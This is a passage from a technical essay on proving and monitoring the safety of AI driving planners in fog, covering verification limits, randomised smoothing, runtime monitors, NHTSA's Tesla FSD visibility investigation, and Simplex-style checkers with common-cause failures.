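A search for failures doesn't bound the failure rate, however many it finds. Suppose it tries 60 settings and the car crashes in 12. That 20% isn't the crash rate on the road, because the search chose settings that looked bad, including some that a car meets every week and some that it may never meet. To turn the crashes into a rate, testers would have to know how often each setting occurs on the road, as with importance sampling. A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the rate either, because it may have explored the wrong branches. Even trying all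 240 settings doesn't help much if the model answers only five times at each, since five safe answers are compatible with a model that answers dangerously 45% of the time. A search can still refute a claim. One reproducible crash in light fog disproves the claim that the car never crashes there, and it gives engineers something to repair.

### Proof for every input

Testing samples the possible inputs, whereas neural-network verification covers all of those within a stated range. As Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, describe it, engineers write down a condition $P$ on the input $x$ and a description $Q$ of unsafe outputs. Software then asks whether any input satisfies

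$$P(x) \ \text{ and } \ Q(\text{network}(x))$$

Verification software can try to prove that no input in a given range makes the network produce an unsafe output. A successful proof covers every input in that range. If some input does produce an unsafe output, the software may find it and give engineers a concrete example of the failure.

The simplest method calculates the range of values each neuron can output, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer's ranges are calculated from that one. If the range at the last layer excludes every unsafe output, the proof is complete. However, the method ignores how the numbers depend on one another. For an $x$ between 0 and 1, it allows $x - x$ to be anything from −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Over many layers,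 this overestimate grows until the final range includes unsafe outputs that can't occur. Better tools track linear relations between the numbers and split the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can double with every split.

An annual competition shows which problems are currently difficult for these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two vision transformers, a type of network related to language models, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They classify images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the task is to prove that the classification stays the same when each pixel value changes by up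 to 1 part in 255. The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Alpamayo R1 has about 80 times as many parameters as that classifier and about 145,000 times as many as the larger transformer. Contest problems are meant to be hard, so their sizes are not an absolute limit, but Corsi and colleagues also conclude that today's VLAs are far beyond what existing tools can handle.

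The ranges of conditions in the contest are as limited as the networks. In another task the camera moves, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. Fog changes an image far more than that, and it changes many pixels together, which a separate limit on each pixel describes badly. Some contest problems suggest a way round this. They connect a generator, a network that draws an image of the road from five numbers, to a second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image. The verifier then checks the estimate for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. An engineer could in principle use one of the numbers to represent fog density, but the proof would cover only the fog that the generator can draw. The contest images are also small, at most 64 × 64 pixels.

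A language model also makes it harder to specify what to prove, because it generates its answer token by token and each token becomes part of the next input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes certifying such models as a fundamental challenge and explores an approach based on formal language theory. Researchers have also begun to work on certificates for models that take images as input, for example in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

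Verifiers can also make mistakes. In 2025, three of the seven tools returned wrong answers or claimed a violation without valid evidence, one of them 55 times. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same input violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues report that, over two months, two researchers had Claude Code write the tool that placed second in 2026. A safety case that relies on a proof must therefore also justify trust in the tool and show that the result holds on the car's computer.

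Corsi and colleagues avoid the size limit by verifying only a small part of the robot's software. A foundation model processes the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The module chooses the action using these numbers and sensor readings, such as 11 lidar distances. The verifier looks for regions of sensor readings in which the module chooses a safe action whatever numbers the foundation model sends. Within the regions it certifies, a hallucination can't cause a collision, subject to a small statistical error in the certificate. But the guarantee assumes that the lidar detects the obstacles. If fog hides one, the module can choose an unsafe action even when the readings fall within a certified region. The safe-distance proof has the same weakness.

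### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks of any size, because it only has to run them. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if this answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

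can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is its L2 length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the common answer has a probability of 99%, the radius $R$ is about 1.2.

Mild camera noise is much larger than that. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 out of 255 has a typical length of

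$$\frac{10}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 15$$

and in a full HD image it would be 98. Published radii for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reach only a few units. The zero-failure bound explains part of the gap. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, testers can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99997, which makes the radius about 4 times $\sigma$. A radius of 15 would then need a $\sigma$ of almost 4, which is noise with a standard deviation four times the whole range from black to white.

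Mild noise still won't necessarily change the network's answer, because a certificate covers the worst possible change of a given length, and random noise is almost never the worst. Suppose the nearest image with a different answer is 1 unit away in one direction, and the boundary between the answers is flat. Noise of length 15 spreads over 150,528 directions and moves the image by only about 0.04 in that one, so it would practically never cross the boundary. Ordinary trials work better for random noise, since testers can draw as many independent samples as they like. Fog is harder to classify. It shifts neighbouring pixels together, and if it changes a typical value by 0.1, its length is 39, well outside any such certified radius.

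Smoothing is also poorly suited to planners. The basic method certifies a choice between fixed answers, such as "yield" or "go", rather than a trajectory, and it is slow. At 0.72 seconds per plan, Alpamayo 1.5 would need 20 hours to process 100,000 copies of one scene.

### Is synthetic fog a fair substitute?

Most of the trials that a carmaker can afford use fog that software has added to clear images. The usual physical model mixes the brightness $J$ of each pixel with the brightness $A$ of the fog:

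$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. When visibility is 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre. A truck then keeps 41% of its contrast at 30 metres and 17% at 60.

The formula models the loss of contrast well if the software has the distance for every pixel. It leaves out other effects of fog, including halos around headlights, droplets on the lens, longer camera exposures, and patches of fog drifting across the road. The software must also alter the lidar and radar data to match the camera image, or the planner receives a combination of readings that never occurs. The other drivers in the recording still behave as they would on a clear day.

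Test results depend on which version of synthetic fog is used, as UniAD's results in two versions showed. Without a shared physical scale, such as visibility in metres, nobody can tell which version is closer to real fog on the road.

A failure in synthetic fog is a good reason to test the same scene in real fog or a fog chamber. A pass is harder to rely on because the simulation may be inaccurate. To check the simulation, testers could drive a route in clear and foggy weather, add synthetic fog of the same visibility to the clear images, and compare the resulting plans with those made in real fog. This would reveal large errors in the simulation but not small ones. For example, 299 encounters in real fog without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but would not confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 1,000.

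## Can the machine detect in time that its sensing has failed?

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs during operation and raises an alarm when the system may be unsafe. It is meant to detect problems that tests before release can't, such as mud on a particular car's camera. Several of the safeguards above need one. The sight-distance rule needs to know the current visibility, and a confidence threshold for fog helps only if software detects the fog and switches to that threshold.

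The alarm also has to come early. Suppose a car enters fog at 20 metres a second, 100 metres before a stationary vehicle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 33 metres, so the car must start braking within the first 67 metres, or 3.3 seconds. If a human supervisor needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake, the monitor has 0.8 seconds to detect the failure and raise the alarm.

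### Checks on a single image

The simplest monitors measure the quality of the image, such as its sharpness or contrast. Some go further and estimate visibility in metres. Two dashes of a lane marking, 15 and 45 metres ahead, stand out from the road about equally well in clear air. In fog the far one fades more, and by the formula for synthetic fog in the previous section, the ratio of their contrasts is

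$$e^{-\beta(45-15)}$$

If the ratio is 0.41, the fog density $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 metres. The planner can use this visibility in the sight-distance rule as a rough upper limit on how far its cameras can see.

An average over the whole image hardly changes when a splash of mud hides one pedestrian. A frozen camera can also deliver a sharp picture of the road as it was ten seconds ago. False alarms are likely too, because worn road markings have little contrast even on a clear day.

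An out-of-distribution detector instead measures how far an image is from those in the training set. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers $z$, and one common score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$M = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average list for the training images and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together. If the list had only one number, $M$ would be the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average. Engineers might set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it.

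A detector that flags unfamiliar images could raise a false alarm on a street with festival decorations, even though every pedestrian is in plain view. It could also make the worse mistake of missing a real danger. If the training set contains plenty of fog, a foggy image is familiar, and the detector may fail to flag it when the fog hides somebody. Adding foggy images to the training set is a sensible way to improve a planner, but it can make this kind of detector less sensitive to fog.

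### Checks between sensors and over time

A car with several types of sensor can compare them. If the camera puts the truck 60 metres ahead and radar puts it at 30, software can divide the difference by the combined uncertainty of the two readings. With standard deviations of 5 metres for the camera and 1 for the radar, this gives

$$\frac{|60-30|}{\sqrt{5^2+1^2}} \approx 5.9$$

A gap of almost six standard deviations between two sensors' readings is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, though, and it finds nothing when both miss the same object. Some disagreements are harmless, because radar also picks up metal drain covers and overhead signs that aren't obstacles. A car with only cameras can compare their overlapping views, but fog degrades all of them together.

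Software can also compare each reading with the ones before it. A truck 30 metres ahead can't be 60 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, and an image that stays identical while the wheels turn must be old. These checks catch sudden faults well but can miss gradual ones. If thickening fog raises the distance reading from 30 to 60 metres over 15 seconds, the readings look the same as those for a truck pulling away at 2 metres a second. The checks also miss any object that perception has never detected, because it produces no inconsistency.

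Plans, as well as distances, can be compared over time, but the right threshold probably depends on the manoeuvre. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) sorts driving clips by what the car is doing. Even with clean images, Alpamayo R1's average error ranges from 1.31 metres when the car keeps its lane to 3.11 metres when it turns right, though the right-turn figure comes from only 40 clips. A change of plan that would be suspicious on a straight road may therefore be ordinary in a turn.

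### Language models as monitors

A vision-language model can also serve as a monitor. Engineers give it the camera image and ask whether anything in the scene is odd, or whether the view is good enough for driving. It is most useful when a scene is clearly visible but easy to misinterpret. For example, a truck might be carrying a load of traffic lights. The image is sharp, the sensor readings agree and the truck moves smoothly, so most of the checks above would find no problem, but a simple planner might try to obey the lights. A vision-language model has a fair chance of recognising them as cargo.

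The evidence is less encouraging when sensing is degraded. GPT-4o usually failed to recognise a splash or an obstruction on the lens, and the VLMs that Marques and colleagues tested missed most unsafe paths when they relied on their own judgement. A VLM monitor typically receives the same images as the planner, so anything that hides a pedestrian from the planner also hides them from the monitor. If both were built from the same general-purpose model, their mistakes will probably coincide even more often.

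A VLM that takes several seconds to answer is also too slow to help within the 0.8 seconds in the fog example. It could still help with lasting problems, such as a lens that has been getting dirtier since the morning.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how a monitor can fail on public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires human supervision. This case is not evidence that a language model was at fault.

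In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the cars had Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged when they entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian.

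By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, reports that FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

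When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it had built what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. Dropping radar also removed a possible cross-check on the cameras. Tesla started work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not necessarily have prevented them.

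A second NHTSA summary with the same title (2026) opened the new stage and extended the concern to the updated system. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

The nine crashes show that ordinary glare and dust can make a monitor fail in a car already on sale, but they can't be used to calculate its failure rate. The list leaves out the monitor's successes, because if an alert came early enough and the driver braked, there was no crash to report. It may also leave out some failures, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

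### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. Several ask for the figures that a safety case for any monitor would need:

- the visibility conditions in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise at all
- the time from when the obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from there to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
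- the time from detection to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each
- for two versions of the monitoring software, the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses
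- any changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what they did to the detection of real problems.

The delays would show how much of the 3.3 seconds in the fog example remains for the driver. The distances are the values of $d$ in the sight-distance rule, measured separately for each observation condition. If Tesla has no such measurements or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions, and why.

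NHTSA is also examining whether drivers notice and understand the alerts. It asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Its letter also quotes public statements, including a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene.

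Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only sensing, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

Tesla's answers don't appear to be public as of December 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests, including the one about false braking, from 12 August to 23 September. Answers to the requests about unrecognised conditions, delays and detection distances were still due on 12 August.

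The answers may never be published in full. In the first stage of the investigation, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked material confidential permanently, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one response had no public version.

The engineering analysis seems to be unfinished. Digital Trends' article on a crash on 13 October 2026, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, describes it as ongoing, and NHTSA appears not to have announced an outcome since.

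Tesla has meanwhile begun to release version 15 of FSD, which adapts speed better to bad weather, according to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical driver interventions but has not explained the comparison. The release also monitors driver attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles and adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. It is unclear whether that mode affects the visibility alerts. Any failure rates that Tesla gives NHTSA for older versions would need new evidence before anyone applied them to version 15.

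### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can do well in tests even though nearly all its alarms on the road would be false. For example, Priyadershi and Frtunikj examined an alarm triggered by a change in Alpamayo R1's written explanation. In heavy fog, it caught 60% of the plans that moved by more than 5 metres and went off for 10.2% of the others. This example assumes that every plan that moved this far was unsafe and that a car could use the alarm without a clean image for comparison.

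The share of alarms that are right, called precision, depends on the recall $r$, the false-alarm rate $f$ and the share $p$ of plans that are unsafe:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

In the heavy-fog test, 47% of the plans were unsafe in this sense. Of all the plans, 28.2% were unsafe and flagged, and 5.4% were safe but flagged anyway, so the alarm's precision (the share of flagged plans that were unsafe) was 0.282 / (0.282 + 0.054), or 84%. If only 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe, an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have a precision of about 0.6%.

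| Unsafe plans | Alarms that are right | False alarms per correct alarm | Risk when the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 84% | 0.2 | 28% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.5 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 17 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 170 | 0.04% |

The alarm is equally sensitive in every row, and only the number of safe plans that can set it off changes. A test set consisting mostly of dense fog therefore makes precision look far better than it would be on an ordinary drive. In dense fog, 28% of the plans that raise no alarm are still unsafe.

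At one plan a second, a 10.2% false-alarm rate means about six false alarms a minute. The rate would probably be lower in good weather. The alarm did better under the mildest noise, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe as typical of a camera sensor, but even then its precision would be only about 2% if 1 plan in 1,000 were unsafe. With the same share of unsafe plans and a recall of 60%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06% for half the alarms to be right.

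Engineers can also use the alarm only where danger is more common. If a visibility estimate first identifies dense fog, and 10% of plans there are unsafe, 40% of the alarms will be right. Or they can require several monitors to agree. Each alarm multiplies the estimated odds of danger by 0.60/0.102, or 5.9, so alarms from three independent monitors with these error rates would raise an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 17%. However, all three would go off in only 22% of the unsafe cases. Monitors that use the same foggy images are also far from independent, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of danger than this calculation suggests.

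### Early warnings and needless stops

Waiting for more images makes an alarm more reliable but delays it. Suppose a monitor gives each image a fog score that averages 0 in clear weather and 2 in fog, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With a threshold of 1 and one image at a time, the monitor raises a false alarm on 16% of clear images and misses 16% of foggy ones. Averaging the scores of nine images cuts the standard deviation to a third, and both error rates fall to 0.13%.

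At ten images a second, collecting nine takes between 0.8 and 0.9 seconds, which uses up all the time available to the monitor in the fog example. In practice the gain is also smaller, because images a tenth of a second apart share the same lens and nearly the same scene. Even a 0.13% chance of a false alarm per decision would produce one about every 11 minutes, at one decision every 0.9 seconds.

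Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the car responds to an alarm, which is a separate design decision. Suppose a monitor raises 170 false alarms for each correct one, and every correct alarm prevents a crash. If the car stops each time, the monitor does more harm than good once more than 1 in 170 needless stops causes an equally bad crash. If the car only slows a little, the same monitor could be worthwhile despite its precision of 0.6%. Too many false alarms may also lead a human supervisor to ignore a real one.

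Experience with Tesla's driver assistance suggests that needless slowing and needless stopping carry different risks. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed an older investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Stopping completely in traffic is more dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it isn't known whether a false alarm had stopped either car.

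## Can a simpler safety system protect against the planner's errors?

An alarm prevents a crash only if something else can then control the car. Engineers often use a second controller that is simple enough to verify, unlike the main planner. This controller can stop many bad plans from reaching the brakes and steering, but not a plan that looks safe because fog has hidden the same obstacle from both the planner and the controller.

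### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is called Simplex. Lui Sha, the University of Illinois computer scientist who developed it, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items. A verified program then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

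A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. The Simplex checker therefore tests only whether the command would keep the machine in a state that the simple controller can handle. It rejects commands that fail this test and allows the rest, even poor ones. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software has a backup based on control laws from the older 747. The 777 should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

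The sight-distance rule sets a similar limit for cars. If a car is going too fast for the visibility, even a perfectly verified fallback can't stop it in time once an obstacle appears, so the checker has to enforce the rule beforehand.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A VLA may propose any plan, but the plan takes effect only while the checker's conditions hold. The checker can hand control to the fallback, which the paper calls switching, or correct a single action and leave the VLA in charge, which it calls shielding.

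The fallback can be checked during operation instead of being proven safe in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). For example, a car could always keep a checked plan for stopping, and accept a new command only if it would still have such a plan afterwards.

However, overriding a planner can make it harder for the robot to finish its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a safety filter's corrections can push a robot away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations. VLAs for robot arms often fail when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, so a correction that prevents a collision may leave the arm in a position from which the VLA can't continue.

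### One cycle with a language model in it

*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind built around GPT-4 and tested on a simulated three-lane motorway. A planner based on model predictive control (MPC) works out the path. At each step, it uses an optimiser and a model of how the car moves to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

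1. Software describes the nearby cars in words, including their lanes, relative speeds and time to collision.
2. GPT-4 picks the left, middle or right lane.
3. The lane becomes a constraint on the optimiser, which looks for the path that gets the car furthest with the smoothest control. The path must stay on the road and keep a distance $L$ from other cars in the chosen lane.
4. If such a path exists, the car follows it, and GPT-4 decides again after five control steps.
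5. If no such path exists, the software reports this to GPT-4, which chooses again.
6. If no choice works, a failsafe keeps the car in its lane and brakes.

GPT-4 chooses the lane and an optimiser then searches for a path, which is much easier than optimising both together. The search also serves as a safety check. If GPT-4 picks a bad lane, the car won't move into it unless the optimiser finds a path that meets the distance constraint.

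The car had no collisions in five test drives, which included more than 300 decisions by GPT-4. In a second study, a more elaborate version changed lanes without a collision in all 17 trials. Without the failsafe, 23.1% of trials ended in a collision, so the failsafe evidently prevented crashes. (That percentage fits 3 collisions in 13 trials, not the 17 trials reported.) But 17 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 16%. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the average delay of 1.7 seconds is unrealistic for real driving.

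The safety check depends on an assumption about sensing. For each nearby car, the software predicts a range of positions, and Wang and colleagues assume that the true position is within it. The failsafe uses the same range. It brakes at

$$\frac{v_e^2 - v_f^2}{2\,(d_{\text{low}} - m)}$$

where $v_e$ is the car's own speed, $v_f$ the speed of the vehicle ahead, $d_{\text{low}}$ the shortest distance in the predicted range and $m$ a margin. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres a second towards a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, and the margin is 5 metres. With the correct distance, the failsafe brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in time. If fog makes the shortest predicted distance 60 metres, it brakes at only 3.6 and hits the vehicle at about 49 km/h.

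As printed in the paper, the distance constraint also has a gap. It requires the car to stay $L$ away from both ends of the other car's predicted range of positions, but it doesn't exclude the positions between them. If fog widens the range to between 50 and 80 metres ahead and $L$ is 10 metres, a position 65 metres ahead satisfies the constraint, although the other car could be there. The software may handle this case correctly. A reviewer can find such a mistake in two lines of algebra, which is the main advantage of a simple checker over a neural network.

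### Checkers in current products

The clearest production example of a conventional system running beside an AI planner is NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, a post on the company's blog, Kani says that the classical safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, and that using the Alpamayo models with it adds a layer of protection. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Neither page reports how often both systems fail together or what the classical stack does in dense fog.

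Waymo's validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". But the layer is itself AI-based, unlike the small, provable checker in a Simplex design. Waymo says the decoder that generates its model's trajectories also generates signals for validating them. It doesn't say how much the validation layer relies on those signals, but if it relies on them heavily, a mistake in the decoder could affect both the plan and the check.

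The electronics trade site All About Circuits describes an NVIDIA computer for robots that runs its safety logic in a separate region of the chip, certified to a high level of an industrial safety standard. This separation meets one of Sha's conditions, that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component. It doesn't help if the safety logic receives a wrong distance.

Research systems vary in how far the safety check depends on the planner. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) keeps VLMs out of its safety layer because they may be slow and hallucinate, and uses an MPC-based planner with a database of knowledge about road scenes. By contrast, the robot-arm filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention (the internal weights that link the instruction to parts of the image) to identify the target, and steers the arm away from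 other objects. This is fast, but if the VLA mistakes one cup for another in a blurred image, the filter would presumably let the gripper approach the wrong one.

In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a rule-based planner takes over from a driving VLA in the CARLA simulator. The simulator gives the rule-based planner the true positions of other road users, so fog does not affect this information. The experiment can therefore test the handover, but not whether the rule-based planner would work in bad weather.

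### When planner and checker are blind together

Zheng and colleagues point out that if a pedestrian is missing from the scene description, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that doesn't match the real one. A checker that uses the same description will approve the plan. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables two safeguards.

Suppose the planner and the checker each fail once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case in a million. Now suppose that all the failures happen in fog, that fog makes up 1% of driving, and that each system fails in 10% of foggy cases. Each still fails once in 1,000 cases overall, but they fail together in

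$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of all cases, 100 times as often. Even this assumes that fog affects the two independently once it is there. If both miss the same objects, the checker adds no protection.

| How the failures occur | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Independently, in all weather | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Only in fog, but independently of each other there | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only in fog, and always in the same cases | 1 in 1,000 |
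| Planner only in fog; checker equally often in all weather, independently | 1 in 1,000,000 |

More generally, if the failures are independent within each observation condition, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar r_1\,\bar r_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the failure rates of the two systems in each condition, $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ their averages over all driving, and the covariance measures how far the rates rise and fall together. In the fog example, the covariance accounts for 99% of the joint failures. Testing the two systems separately and multiplying their average failure rates misses this term completely. To measure it, engineers have to run the planner and the checker together on the same foggy scenes.

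Training two separate networks may not make their errors independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined correlated errors in image-recognition networks and concluded that their errors can't be assumed to be independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The paper cautions that its findings don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

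### Sensors with different weaknesses

As the last row of the table shows, the checker's failure rate must not rise in the conditions that disable the planner, though the checker doesn't have to be better than the planner overall. For fog, this means giving the checker sensors that fog affects less.

How engineers connect the sensors matters too. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts a single channel that merges camera, radar and lidar data with two independent channels, and raises the possibility that a car could drive safely on radar and lidar alone. Mud on a camera lens would leave a separate radar and lidar channel working, but in a merged channel it can affect the car's only description of the scene.

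Lidar is a weaker backup in fog than it may seem. Its light has to cross the fog twice, so the signal from an object at distance $d$ falls by a factor of

$$e^{-2\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ is the fog density. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, then at 100 metres of visibility the return falls to 17% of its clear-air strength from 30 metres away and to 3% from 60 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that fog, heavy rain and snow all affect both cameras and lidar, though they expect the two to make different kinds of mistake.

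Radar is much better suited to the job. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog and fine dust barely affect it. Raindrops are closer to that length, so heavy rain weakens the signal more. Waymo reports that its radar works through fog, dust and rain. Its vice-president for onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company's models had far better visibility with cameras, lidar and radar together than when one was missing. The physics supports this claim, but Waymo has a commercial interest in it, and the article gives no measurements.

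RoboDriveVLM had a lower collision rate in simulated fog when it used lidar and radar, which also supports his view. But all the sensors fed one model, so the result provides little evidence about a separate checker.

Irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. More seriously, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object, because the software sometimes has trouble distinguishing it from the background. In fog that blinds the camera, all three sensors could therefore miss a stationary car. The paper concludes that using different types of sensor reduces common causes of failure but doesn't remove them.

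*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults unrelated to weather, such as frozen or late images that enter the system before it combines the sensors' data, and calibration errors that shift an object's apparent position while every sensor seems healthy. A second type of sensor may reveal such a fault if the software compares the readings, but adding the sensor doesn't by itself correct it.

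### What is a safe fallback?

Even if a checker detects every bad plan, the vehicle or robot needs a better action to take instead. For a car, engineers call this a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It may mean slowing down, stopping in the lane or pulling over.

Stopping in a live lane is often the easiest response to program, but in fog it can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose visibility is 50 metres and a driver approaches from behind at 80 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver hits the stopped car at about 62 km/h. If the car ahead is instead moving at a steady 40 km/h, the same driver closes the gap by only 27 metres before matching its speed, and there is no collision. At 40 km/h the car ahead could also stop within the visible distance if it met an obstacle. Slowing down is therefore the better first response here, provided the car can still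 follow its lane and detect what is ahead.

Pulling onto the hard shoulder gets the car out of traffic, but first the sensors have to confirm that the shoulder exists and is empty. The car could save a path while its sensors can still detect the shoulder, though the path would soon be out of date.

What counts as safe also varies from one machine to another.

| Machine | Possible fallback | What it still needs |
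|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down, then pull over | Lane position, distance to obstacles, an empty shoulder |
| Robot arm | Hold still | Brakes or motor power, and nothing dangerous in the gripper |
| Drone | Hover | Power and an estimate of its own position |
| Balancing robot | Kneel or sit | Power, a sense of balance and clear floor |
| Fighter aircraft | Roll and pull up | Enough speed and height |

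*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the manoeuvre performed by Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, as an example of a fallback that engineers define in advance. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a two-legged robot can't simply cut its power, because it would fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. The robot can use gyroscopes to stay upright without cameras, but before it kneels it must check that no child is standing beside it.

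### A language model as the cautious driver

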